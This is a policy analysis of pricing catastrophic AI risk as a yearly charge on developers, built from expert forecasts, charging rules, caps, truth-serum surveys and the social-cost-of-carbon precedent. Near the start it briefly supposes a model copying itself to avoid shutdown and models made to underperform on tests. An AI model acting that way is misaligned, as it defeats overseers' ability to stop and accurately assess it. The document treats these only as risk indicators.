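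The regulator would also have to decide what to charge between the two cases. The midpoint between 0.08% and 1% is 0.54% on an ordinary scale but 0.28% on a logarithmic one, which would roughly halve the bill. She would also need a trustworthy measure of progress. METR's figure doubled in less than three weeks when METR added a single model, and each problem on a 15-problem test is worth almost seven percentage points. If developers' bills rose with their test scores, they would have a reason to keep their best models away from the testers or make them underperform. An industry-wide measure would weaken that incentive, but a careful developer would then pay more because its rivals had advanced faster.

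Benchmarks may not be the right thing to watch. Faster economic growth would not have changed the median estimate in either group of the adversarial collaboration, whereas evidence that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown would have raised the sceptics' figure tenfold. How much an index built on that evidence would change the charge depends on how the regulator combines the estimates. If the two groups' medians are treated as two estimates, the evidence would raise their geometric mean from 1.5% to 5%, but their mean only from 11.4% to 13%, because the concerned group is already pessimistic. A regulator who charges on the mean would learn more from progress in controlling AI, which would lead the concerned group to lower its estimates.

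## How large the charge becomes and who could pay it

A regulator has to turn forecasts that cover most of a century into a charge for one year, whichever experts she trusts. For many published forecasts, that charge is larger than the revenue of the companies that would have to pay it.

### From a forecast for the century to a yearly bill

If the risk is the same every year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for n years is the chance of avoiding one for a single year, multiplied by itself n times. A probability of P over n years therefore corresponds to a yearly probability of

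p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave a 10% chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, if progress is rapid. Over the 74 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100, this comes to about 0.14% a year. The panel's 2% for slow progress comes to about 0.027% a year.

The regulator also needs to put a dollar value on the deaths. American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. If a tenth of the roughly 340 million people in the United States died, the loss at $10 million each would be $340 trillion. That makes the yearly charge on the whole industry about $480 billion under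 rapid progress and $93 billion under slow progress.

A loss of $340 trillion is almost twelve times what the country produces in a year, which makes the calculation look absurd. But the regulator is pricing a small risk to each person. The $480 billion comes to about $1,400 per American, in return for removing a one-in-7,000 chance of dying that year. That is close to the size of risk that agencies use to work out the value of a life, which is often around one in 10,000, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

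The XPT's extinction forecasts, which cover the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, give a much wider range. Extinction would kill all 340 million Americans, a loss of $3,400 trillion.

| Forecast | Yearly probability | Loss | Yearly charge on the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 5th percentile (extinction) | 0.0000012% | $3,400 trillion | $41 million |
| LEAP, slow progress (a tenth of people die) | 0.027% | $340 trillion | $93 billion |
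| XPT, median superforecaster (extinction) | 0.0049% | $3,400 trillion | $166 billion |
| LEAP, rapid progress (a tenth of people die) | 0.14% | $340 trillion | $480 billion |
| XPT, median AI expert (extinction) | 0.039% | $3,400 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| XPT, 95th percentile (extinction) | 0.59% | $3,400 trillion | $20 trillion |

The highest charge is nearly 500,000 times the lowest. It equals about 70% of annual US GDP, or $59,000 per person per year. The method fails at that size because most people could not pay that much.

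The choice of charging rule affects the charge less than the choice of expert. With the seven participants who answered zero left out, the mean of the XPT's yearly probabilities gives a charge of about $4.1 trillion, the median $440 billion and the geometric mean of odds $190 billion.

A regulator who charges on the mean should convert each forecast to a yearly figure before averaging. Suppose one expert puts the risk by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 50%. Their yearly figures are 0.014% and 0.93%, with a mean of 0.47%. Averaging first and converting afterwards gives 0.40%, which makes the charge about a sixth too low.

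### Risk that is not spread evenly

The formula assumes the danger is the same in 2027 as in 2090, which few forecasters believe. LEAP's experts gave figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100, so a regulator can calculate a separate yearly charge for each period. The result is approximate, since the median expert for one date may not be the median expert for another.

| Period | Rapid progress | Slow progress |
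|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | $850 billion a year | $68 billion a year |
| 2031–2050 | $700 billion a year | $157 billion a year |
| 2051–2100 | $370 billion a year | $69 billion a year |

Under rapid progress, spreading the risk evenly would undercharge developers in the years before 2030, when the experts think the danger is greatest.

For the XPT's superforecasters, the error is in the opposite direction and much larger. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. Spread over eight years, the 2030 figure gives a charge of about $425 million a year. The 2100 figure, spread the same way over the years to 2100, gives $166 billion a year, nearly 400 times as much. A regulator billing developers for next year should therefore use the forecast with the nearest date, even though the surveys'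 headline figures are usually for 2100 or have no date.

### How far the choice of loss moves the charge

Estimates of the loss also differ, though by less than estimates of its probability. With the yearly probability fixed at 0.14%, the charge depends on the loss as follows.

| What the regulator counts | Loss | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of Americans, at $100,000 per year of life lost | $146 trillion | $210 billion |
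| A tenth of Americans, at $7 million each | $238 trillion | $340 billion |
| A tenth of Americans, at $10 million each | $340 trillion | $480 billion |
| A tenth of Americans, at $16.5 million each | $561 trillion | $800 billion |
| A tenth of everyone alive, at $10 million each | $8,200 trillion | $12 trillion |

The values of $7 million and $16.5 million are the ends of the range the US Department of Transportation used in 2021, and using the higher one multiplies the charge by 2.4. The first row uses Shulman and Thornley's count of about 14.6 billion years of life that Americans would have ahead of them. Counting foreigners multiplies the charge by 24. There is a precedent for counting them, since the Biden administration included harm to people abroad in its social cost of carbon.

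For extinction, the regulator must also decide whether to count people who would never be born. The Stanford economist Charles Jones gives them modest weight in one version of his model in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025). He adds a future population the size of today's and values each future life at twice the remaining life of an average American, which triples the loss. Shulman and Thornley would give future generations a limited role in government policy. They argue that giving future generations overwhelming weight would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters wouldn't accept this. But they think governments should fund projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, if people alive now are willing to pay for them.

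The charge depends heavily on the size of the loss as well as its probability. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, which is about 4% a year. If the event costs $100 billion, the charge is $4 billion a year. If it kills 50 people and does no other damage, the charge is $20 million a year. This event is nearly thirty times as likely in a given year as the catastrophe under rapid progress, yet even the larger charge is less than a hundredth of $480 billion.

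### What the developers earn

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known developers of advanced AI, don't publish regular audited accounts, so the comparison has to rest on press reports. Axios (September 2026) relied on unnamed sources for *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, and Reuters (August 2026) relied on a single source for *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. Both figures are unaudited run rates, typically a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so neither company has necessarily earned that much in any actual year. Google and Meta publish audited accounts, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so their total revenue is little guide to what their AI models bring in.

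The two run rates total about $135 billion. The LEAP charge for slow progress would take about 70% of that, and the charge for rapid progress would be 3.6 times as large. Developers also have to pay for staff and computing out of this revenue.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the developers because LEAP's question covers AI from any source, including models built in China and models that anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic shouldn't have to pay for all of that risk. A developer responsible for a quarter of it would owe about $23 billion a year under slow progress and $120 billion under rapid progress. OpenAI might be able to pay the smaller bill, but the larger one is well above its run rate.

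### When the charge is a ban

A charge higher than what a product can earn works as a ban, because the developer won't sell the product. Sometimes a ban is the right result, because the product would cause more expected harm than it is worth to its developer and users together.

The ban can end services that are worth keeping, though, because users often value a product at more than they pay for it. Suppose people value AI services at $600 billion a year but pay $135 billion for them, and the expected harm is $480 billion. The services are worth keeping because their value exceeds the harm. But developers could cover the charge only by raising their prices several times over, and many customers would leave before prices reached what the most eager users would pay. A government that wanted to keep the services would have to charge less than the expected harm or pay part of the charge itself.

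Once a charge is high enough to act as a ban, raising the risk estimate has no further effect. The two companies' combined run rate is $135 billion, which equals the charge on a $340 trillion loss at a yearly risk of 0.04%, or about 2.9% by 2100. If the regulator's estimate is above 2.9%, the charge exceeds that run rate, and it doesn't matter to the companies whether the estimate is 5% or 50%. The three XPT averages of extinction risk differ by a factor of more than 20, but all produce charges above $135 billion. Choosing between the mean and the median would make no difference there, since any of the rules would close the industry.

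The threshold rises with revenue. With ten times the revenue, the companies would owe more than they earned only if the regulator's estimate of the risk by 2100 were above about 25%. A charge that would shut the industry down today might therefore be affordable in a few years, if the risk did not grow along with sales.

### What a cap does

The government could avoid an accidental ban by capping the charge. A cap of 20% of revenue would be $27 billion for the two companies together. The charge would reach this cap at a yearly probability of 0.008%, or about 0.6% by 2100. LEAP's slow and rapid forecasts are both above that, so the companies would pay $27 billion under either. Every estimate above 0.6% by 2100 would lead to the same charge, so the choice of charging rule matters only if some of the rules give a figure below that.

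The seven-expert panel shows the same effect for a single developer. A $1 billion cap makes the bill $1 billion under the mean, the ambiguity-averse figure and the upper bound, but the bill stays at $100 million under the median and $75 million under the geometric mean of odds. People who disagree about how to treat the most worried expert could drop the argument if they agreed on the cap.

Any cap on the charge would also be disputed, and setting one amounts to choosing a probability. Under a $1 billion cap, a developer with a 20% chance of causing a $100 billion loss would pay as if the chance were 1%, and the public would bear the other $19 billion of expected harm. Requiring developers to insure for a fixed amount has the same effect.

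### A bill that the developer can't pay

Charging in advance is supposed to solve the judgment-proof problem, but a very large charge brings it back before any harm has occurred.

Suppose a developer owes $120 billion and can raise at most $50 billion by selling assets, borrowing and issuing shares. A safety measure that halved its risk would cut its bill to $60 billion, but it would still pay $50 billion, so the measure would save it nothing. The company would have ignored a $120 billion lawsuit for the same reason.

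If a developer can't afford the charge, the timing of the payment determines who bears the shortfall. If payment is due before the developer trains or releases a model, the developer can't go ahead, and the charge is a ban. If payment is due at the end of the year, the developer may release the model, earn what it can and go bankrupt when the bill arrives. By then the public has borne a year's risk, and creditors may sell the model to a buyer in a country that has no charge. Collecting the money before release avoids this. Collecting it for models already in use would be harder, because the regulator would have to be willing to shut down a product that millions of people rely on. A government that isn't willing to do that will probably forgive the debt, and developers will expect it to.

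### How much is worth spending on safety

The charge measures how much harm a developer should expect to cause. How much anyone should spend to prevent that harm also depends on whether the spending works.

Jones models this second question by assuming that a single risk of extinction arrives after ten years and that people give up some consumption during those years to reduce it. In the baseline case the risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones values an average American's remaining life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%.

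In some cases it is zero. Jones gives an approximate test, under which spending is worthwhile only if

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay > 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. Willingness to pay is the expected value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 gives 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if the risk stayed at 1% but spending were five times less effective. Jones ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0% and 2% and a range of values for the other inputs. The best amount was zero in 33.1% of them and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%.

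A single probability is therefore enough to set a charge, but a safety budget also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In a rough calculation in his paper, Jones multiplies a 1% risk by a low estimate of how strongly the risk responds to spending, and finds that society should spend at least 1.8% of GDP. In another rough calculation, in slides he presented in July 2025, he gets 1.8% again by starting from a 0.1% risk and assuming that spending works ten times as well.

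The model also supports using the mean when only one probability can be used. The benefit of spending is proportional to the risk, so a planner who finds risks of 0.1% and 1.9% equally credible should act as if the risk were 1%. She should not average the best budgets for the two risks, which would be zero and about 23% of GDP.

Jones's percentages look too high, however. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, but by his own figures, removing all of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years of GDP. The recommended programme therefore costs more than twice its largest possible benefit. This appears to be because the model counts ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If it counted lost consumption in all ten years, it would recommend 15.8% of GDP for a risk of roughly 10%, 8.3% for a risk of 5%, and nothing for a risk below about 2.4%.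 The paper is a preliminary draft, but the slides from July repeat its results.

Safety work may still be worth the money, because Jones's baseline is a pessimistic estimate of how much spending can reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic. They estimate that a decade of American spending on pandemic defences, nuclear security and AI safety would cost less than $400 billion and cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would cut the risk of extinction by only about 0.005 points.

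Shulman and Thornley's calculation uses cautious inputs. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. The programme passes the cost-benefit test by a wide margin, and would break even if it cut the risk by only 0.06 points. Their own best estimate is a cut of 0.5 points. They don't defend even the 0.1-point figure in detail, and say only that it is a low bar the programme plausibly clears.

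They also rely on a high estimate of the danger. They combine a 10% risk from AI over the next century with 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war, which gives 17%. They then apply the yearly formula to decades, which assumes equal risk in each and gives 1.85% for the next one. They acknowledge reasons to think that the present decade is safer than later ones. Someone who puts the decade's risk at 0.05% can't believe that any programme would cut it by 0.1 percentage points.

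The AI part of the programme is easier to justify. Shulman and Thornley put its cost at up to $10 billion over the decade. With their cautious inputs, it would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Even if that chance is only 0.01%, the programme would be worth funding if it removed about 15% of the risk. A charge of $1 billion a year on the industry would cover the cost and equal less than 1% of the two largest developers' reported revenue.

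## How developers respond to each rule

A regulator who charges for catastrophic risk wants to change developers' behavior as well as collect money. The total charge (the level) affects whether a developer releases a model, and the amount by which safety work would reduce the charge (the slope) affects how much the developer spends on that work.

### Level and slope

If safety work led all seven experts on the panel to cut their estimates by four fifths, the developer would save $80 million under the median, about $3 billion under the mean and $16 billion under the upper bound. It would save nothing under a flat fee. If the mean is the right measure of expected harm, the public gains about $3 billion from the work, but a developer charged on the upper bound would have reason to spend $10 billion on it, more than three times that gain.

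A regulator can still charge riskier developers more, while removing most of the overall burden, by returning the money to the industry. Sweden introduced a scheme like this in 1992 for nitrogen oxides from large boilers. Plants pay for what they emit, and the state returns the money in proportion to the energy they produce, so the dirtier plants in effect pay the cleaner ones. If two AI developers of equal size owed $1 billion and $6 billion, each would get back $3.5 billion, and the careless one would pay the careful one a net $2.5 billion.

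The refund weakens the incentive to lower the charge when there are few developers, because a developer that cuts its own charge also shrinks the pool it shares. With two equal developers, each loses half of its saving, and with ten it loses a tenth. The industry as a whole would pay nothing net, so the scheme would not stop a release whose danger outweighs its value if every rival's model were just as dangerous.

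### Whom the developer has to convince

Safety work lowers the charge only if it changes the experts' estimates. The table shows how much the developer saves if only one of the panel's seven experts lowers her estimate.

| Change in one expert's estimate | Saving under the median | Saving under the mean | Saving under the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 5% | nothing | $2.14 billion | $15 billion |
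| 5% to 1% | nothing | $571 million | nothing |
| 1% to 0.1% | nothing | $129 million | nothing |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | $90 million | $13 million | nothing |

To lower its charge under the median, the developer has to persuade the middle expert. If she worries about cyberattacks and the three more worried experts fear engineered epidemics, the developer has a financial reason to work on preventing cyberattacks and none to work on preventing epidemics. Under the upper bound, it has to persuade the most worried expert, even if the other six think her fear is far-fetched. Once her estimate falls to 5%, it equals the second-highest, and the developer saves nothing more unless it persuades both experts.

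If the charge is based on the mean, lowering any expert's estimate by one percentage point saves the developer $143 million, but only the experts with high estimates can lower them by much. The developer therefore works mainly on the risks that worry those experts. That is the right priority if the regulator finds all seven experts equally credible, but a poor one if the 20% estimate is a mistake.

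The most worried expert may also be hard to persuade, as the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration was. If nothing a developer does will lower the top estimate, a charge on the upper bound stays very high whatever the developer does, and the developer can only pay or give up. But real progress in controlling AI might persuade people where arguments didn't, as that group expected.

None of this works if the survey asks about AI in general, as most published surveys do. One company's precautions will hardly change an expert's estimate for the whole industry, so the regulator has to ask about each developer separately and let the experts see what that developer has done.

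### Seats on the panel

Persuading experts is slow, so a developer may find it easier to influence who the experts are. For example, it could try to get the regulator to replace the expert who estimates 20% with a second one who estimates 0.0001%. Campaigners could try the reverse.

| Charging rule | Original panel | After the developer's swap | After the campaigners' swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | $75 million | $13 million | $440 million |
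| Median | $100 million | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Mean | $3.73 billion | $873 million | $6.59 billion |
| Ambiguity-averse figure (squaring) | $7.8 billion | $1.9 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Upper bound | $20 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion |

Moulin's theorem about misreporting assumes a fixed panel, so it doesn't prevent developers from shifting the median by changing who is on the panel. Swapping one expert can move the median tenfold in either direction, while the developer's swap cuts the mean by a factor of about four.

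The order is different in dollars. The developer's swap saves it $90 million under the median, $2.86 billion under the mean and $15 billion under the upper bound, so it has the most reason to lobby over appointments under the upper bound. If the regulator bars anyone with a conflict of interest, the developer might not need to lobby, because it could disqualify the most worried expert by hiring her. Her departure would save it $15 billion under the upper bound, $2.7 billion under the mean and about $45 million under the median.

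A larger panel protects the median much better than it protects the mean. With seventy experts, ten for each of the seven answers, the developer could replace four of those who say 20% with sceptics and the median would still be 0.1%. Each replacement would cut a charge based on the mean by $286 million.

### Whether research pays

A developer can also study how dangerous its model is. To see how this affects the charge, suppose the regulator's uncertainty about the yearly risk follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.1% and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. She thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the risk is between 0.01% and 1%. An honest study, which reports whatever it finds, would halve the standard deviation. The two-thirds range would then run from about a third of the new median to about three times it. Nobody knows in advance what the new median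 will be.

On average, the study leaves the mean at 1.42%. Any honest study leaves the mean unchanged on average, because a regulator who expected the results to lower her mean would already have a reason to lower it. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Her mean is 0.505%, and the charge on a $100 billion loss is $505 million. If a study reveals the answer, the charge becomes either $10 million or $1 billion, and the average of those is also $505 million.

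By contrast, the study raises the median on average, from 0.1% to 0.73%. The study is as likely to multiply the median by a given factor as to divide it by that factor, but a tenfold rise from 0.1% adds 0.9 percentage points, while a tenfold fall removes only 0.09.

Two effects pull a high percentile in opposite directions. Before the study, the 95th percentile is 44 times the median, and afterwards it is only 6.6 times the median. But the median itself has risen 7.3-fold on average, which slightly outweighs the narrowing, so the 95th percentile goes from 4.4% to 4.9%. At the 99th percentile the narrowing wins, and the average falls from 21% to 10.6%. (The lognormal curve again includes some impossible probabilities above 100%, which affect the exact figures, but the result for the mean doesn't depend on the curve.)

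These averages describe a developer that has to pay the charge whatever the study finds, perhaps because it has already published the weights. A developer that hasn't released its model can shelve it if the study makes the charge too high, so it gains more from research than these averages show. The last column of the table shows how a free study would change the expected profit of a developer that stands to earn $800 million and releases only if the charge is lower than that.

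| Charging rule | Charge before the study | Average charge after | Change in expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $100 million | $730 million | $140 million less |
| Mean | $1.42 billion | $1.42 billion | $470 million more |
| 95th percentile | $4.4 billion | $4.9 billion | $290 million more |
| 99th percentile | $21 billion | $10.6 billion | $190 million more |

Under the mean, if there were no study, the developer would shelve the model and earn nothing. A study has about a 76% chance of bringing the charge below $800 million, and the resulting profits average $470 million. Because the charge equals the expected harm, the study is also worth $470 million to the developer and the public together. Under the median, the developer already plans to release the model, pay $100 million and keep $700 million. A study could only put that plan at risk or lower the charge a little, so the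 developer would refuse one even if somebody else paid for it.

Charging at a high percentile rewards developers for research, but by less than the research is worth, because the charge still exceeds the expected harm afterwards. An ambiguity-averse charge falls on average after a study like this one, because its loading for uncertainty shrinks as the uncertainty does.

Under the mean, the study has an 84% chance of lowering the charge and a 16% chance of raising it, often by a lot. A developer that could run it secretly and publish only favorable results would cut its average charge from $1.42 billion to about $450 million without making anything safer. The regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to register each study before it starts and assuming the worst about any they don't report.

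### When ignorance lowers the bill

Earthquake engineers have complained for some time about rules that discourage research. American standards for nuclear plants use mean estimates to set the earthquake that a plant must withstand. Hashemi, Elkhoraibi and Gregor (2019) show in *Explicit Incorporation of Uncertainties in Determination of Safe Shutdown Earthquake* that this can penalise operators for investigating their site. They calculated the requirement for a layer of soil over hard rock under low, moderate and high uncertainty about the soil. At the frequency where the soil amplified shaking most, the requirement was lowest under high uncertainty.

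Ulmer, Rodriguez-Marek and Green, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in Site Effects in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, explain how this happens. Soil amplifies shaking most near one frequency, which depends on the soil's stiffness and depth. Engineers who are unsure of the soil average several models that peak at different frequencies, which produces a low, broad hump. In a simplified case, three equally likely models each predict fourfold amplification at a different one of three frequencies and none at the other two. The average amplification is twofold at all three. If the operator drills and finds out which model is right, the estimate at that model's peak frequency doubles to fourfold, and the operator may have to build a stronger plant.

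This is consistent with the rule that nobody can expect research to raise a mean. At any one frequency, the average after drilling is still twofold, because the figure is fourfold a third of the time and unchanged otherwise. But the peak does rise, and the operator's costs may depend on the peak. An AI regulator would create the same problem if she charged only for the most probable danger. Suppose she estimated the probability of engineered epidemics, cyberattacks and loss of control at 2% each, and a study changed these figures to 4%, 1% and 1%. A charge on the most probable danger would double, while a charge on all three would stay the same, since both sets of figures add up to 6%.

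Hashemi and his co-authors propose replacing the mean with a higher percentile, such as the 84th, and scaling the result so that operators of a well-studied site must build for the same shaking as now. The requirement would rise for operators who know less than that and fall for those who know more. Applied to an actual nuclear plant, the formula lowered the requirement by 11% for a building engineers had modelled in detail and raised it by 9.5% for a pump house they had modelled crudely. In a separate study, Hashemi, Gregor and Ostadan found that extra site data could lower the shaking estimated at the 84th percentile, while the mean was less sensitive to how they modelled the site.

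That remedy would backfire for AI, because the uncertainty is much larger. If a study halves the standard deviation σ, measured in natural logarithms, a percentile falls on average only if it lies more than 0.75σ standard deviations above the centre. In the worked example by Hashemi, Elkhoraibi and Gregor, σ ranges from 0.6 to 1.1, so the 84th percentile, one standard deviation above the centre, is high enough to fall. In the AI example σ is 2.3, so only the 96th percentile or higher would fall. An AI charge based on the 84th percentile would rise from $1 billion to an average of $2.3 billion after the study.

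### Paying experts to tell the truth

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so a regulator would want to survey them about risk, but they also gain the most from a low estimate. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a way to include them. Every developer that trains a model above a certain amount of computing power would have to buy a government indemnity and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do and get the probability of each from a regular survey, perhaps yearly, of independent experts and developers. A developer that skipped a survey couldn't train a new frontier model until the next survey.

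To reward careful, honest answers without waiting for a catastrophe, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2004. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. The score for an answer is

score = log (share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)

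where the average is a geometric mean. Respondents earn money for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, and a further score rewards accurate predictions.

Experts expect to score higher by answering honestly because they treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose the question is whether a developer's yearly risk is above 1%. Worried experts predict that 40% of respondents will say yes, and sceptics predict 10%. A worried expert trusts her own 40% and expects the sceptics to pull the group's average prediction below it, so she expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. She expects a score of 0.83 for saying yes and −0.24 for saying no. A sceptic expects 90% to say no and thinks the worried experts will make the group underestimate that, so she expects 0.04 for saying no and −0.14 for saying yes.

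An unusual opinion can score well if it is more common than the group predicted, for example if 2% of respondents give an answer and the group predicted 1%. Under the reciprocal scoring that the XPT used, an unusual opinion may score badly. But Prelec's proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes a large sample and applies only if respondents expect the others to be honest too. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) lists the need for a large pool of respondents as a major drawback. On the seven-expert panel, where everyone gives a different answer, the scores would mean very little. The regulator would need dozens of respondents and would have to group their probabilities into bands.

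A developer's wish for a low fee can easily outweigh the reward for an honest answer. If an employee on the seven-expert panel believed the risk was 1% but answered zero, the company would save $143 million if the fee were based on the mean estimate. Trout's first suggestion is to make the payments for honesty much larger. In an experiment described below, the expected reward for honesty was about twice what a participant could gain by lying. At that ratio, the expected reward for one person's answer here would be almost $290 million. With seventy respondents, the gain from lying would fall to about $14 million, which would still require a large reward to exceed.

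His alternative is to calculate each developer's fee without its own answer. A developer's answer then affects only its rivals' fees, so the developer gains nothing by understating the risk unless its rivals do the same in return. Trout calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the developers would pay less if they colluded but each does better by breaking the agreement. However, a developer that breaks the agreement may prefer exaggerating the risk to reporting it honestly. If the employee who believes 1% said 20%, each rival whose fee was based on the mean of the seven answers would owe another $2.7 billion. Fees based on the median would not change, because 1% is already above the median. But an employee who believed 0.01% and said 100% would raise rivals' median-based fees from $100 million to $1 billion.

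Collusion is a serious threat because the same few companies would take part in the survey repeatedly, and each could punish a rival in the next round for breaking an agreement. Trout would impose heavy fines for collusion, pay whistleblowers modest rewards and make sure independent experts far outnumber developers. He would also bar participants from polling experts just before the official survey, since the method relies on people predicting others' answers from their own knowledge.

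Another weakness of Trout's fee is that it does little to reward a developer's own precautions. He recommends basing the fee on computing power and surveying experts about the chance of disaster from a model trained with a given amount. One developer's precautions would then lower its fee only by making experts less worried about all models of that size, so its rivals would benefit as much as it does. Trout would therefore spend the fees on safety research through quadratic financing. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government tops up each project until its total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million in total, while a single developer's $4 million would get no top-up. This makes shared research more attractive, but it doesn't reward a developer for being careful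 with its own model.

### How well the truth serum has worked

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) has the most encouraging results. Weaver and Prelec showed 133 people a list of names and terms from fields such as philosophy and life sciences and asked which they recognised. A third of the items were made up. With ordinary payment, people claimed to recognise 20% of the fakes. When they were paid 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, the figure rose to 42%. Under the truth serum it was 14%, whether or not they also earned the 10 cents.

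Participants in that experiment were told that the scoring rewarded honesty, which alone might have changed their behaviour. In a second experiment, with 117 students, Weaver and Prelec showed people what they had earned after each item and raised the payment for claiming recognition to 25 cents. People claimed 55% of the fakes with that payment alone and 16% with the truth serum as well, and they claimed fewer as the survey went on. The scores were fairly stable between 10 and 36 respondents, which is somewhat reassuring for a regulator with a small panel, though the questions had only two possible answers.

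Later tests have gone less well. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to repeat an earlier finding that the method changes people's answers to opinion questions and found no significant difference from ordinary payment. In Neville and Williams (2025), *Does Truth Pay?*, 877 people rated statements that many would be embarrassed to agree with, such as that some groups are simply inferior to others. If the method made people more candid, they should have agreed more often, but they agreed less, with an average score of about 23 compared with 25 for ordinary payment on a scale from 10 to 50. Neville and Williams suggest that participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and concede that they themselves may have misjudged which answers people find embarrassing.

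The mixed results may reflect how much reason people had to misreport. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022), in *Incentives in surveys*, asked people about their health and well-being and found that the truth serum made no difference to ordinary questions. When they added default answers, which people tend to accept without thinking, the truth serum reduced that tendency in the questions about well-being. A developer facing a large fee has a strong reason to misreport, and the method has done best in that situation. But the results vary even there. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021 review) reports a test in which people said whether they would pay for several goods, and the truth serum removed their exaggeration for only one of the goods.

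These experiments used small payments and questions about familiar things. None asked specialists for the probability of a disaster when a low answer could save their employer millions. A regulator could run a more realistic test before relying on the method. She could ask developers' staff and independent experts how likely certain events are within the next year, such as a security breach at a particular company, and later check whether the staff's estimates were consistently too low.

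## Which rule people who disagree could accept

Developers and the people they put at risk are unlikely to agree on the probability of a catastrophe, however long they argue. They might still accept a charge if they think the regulator reached it fairly. Five conditions make that more likely:

- The regulator can explain in a few sentences why the bill is as large as it is.
- She fixed the rule before she knew what charge it would produce.
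- The rule treats sceptical and worried experts evenly.
- The charge survives when a developer challenges it in court.
- The next government keeps the rule even if it dislikes the result.

These conditions only help a regulator choose among rules it already has reason to consider, since a charge of one dollar per model would meet most of them and do no good. They are also hard to meet all at once, as the American government found when it tried to put a price on climate damage.

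### The social cost of carbon

Federal agencies used the social cost of carbon, the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, to compare the benefits of rules that cut emissions with their costs. Nobody pays it, but it posed the same problem as a charge on AI risk, because officials needed a figure and the experts disagreed.

Agencies began to estimate the social cost of carbon after a federal appeals court ruled against the highway safety agency in 2008, according to *Social Cost of Carbon* on the law blog Global ELR. The agency had put no value on the emissions that its fuel economy rule would prevent because published estimates varied so much, but the court held that the right value was certainly not zero. At first each agency picked its own figure. The Department of Transportation used $2 a tonne for harm within the United States and $33 for harm worldwide, while the Department of Energy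 used a range that began at zero.

The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon replaced these with common figures in its *Technical Support Document* (2010). It ran three economic models of climate change (DICE, PAGE and FUND) on five projections of growth and emissions. It ran each combination at discount rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%, which determine how much future harm counts today. This gave 45 probability distributions for the harm from one tonne.

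The group gave each model and each projection equal weight and took the mean. It saw no consensus on the right discount rate, so it published a separate mean for each rate rather than averaging across them: $5 at 5%, $21 at 3% and $35 at 2.5%. It added a fourth value of $65, the 95th percentile at the 3% rate, to represent damage worse than expected. It called $21 the central value but urged agencies to consider the full range.

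Taking the mean can favour sceptics, as it did here. At the 3% rate, the five projections average about $28 in DICE, $30 in PAGE and $6 in FUND. The median of those three averages would have been $28, so FUND's low results cut the central figure by about a quarter. On the seven-expert panel, the outlier is high instead of low.

A regulator who followed the same method for the panel would average the estimates and publish a separate charge for each disputed value of the loss. If people disagreed about whether to count a loss of $50 billion, $100 billion or $200 billion, she would publish charges of $1.87 billion, $3.73 billion and $7.46 billion. She would also list $20 billion as the upper bound.

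### Up, down and gone

Later administrations changed the figure substantially. The table gives the central value at each stage, in dollars of different years, so small differences mean little.

| When | Central value per tonne | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 for 2010 emissions | First common figure |
| 2016 | $36 for 2015 emissions | Newer versions of the three models |
| 2017–2020 | $7 for 2020 emissions | Agencies counted only harm within the United States |
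| 2021 | $51 for 2020 emissions | Return to the 2016 method, with inflation |
| 2023 | $190 for 2020 emissions | EPA's new models and a 2% discount rate |
| 2025 | None | The White House ended the common figure |

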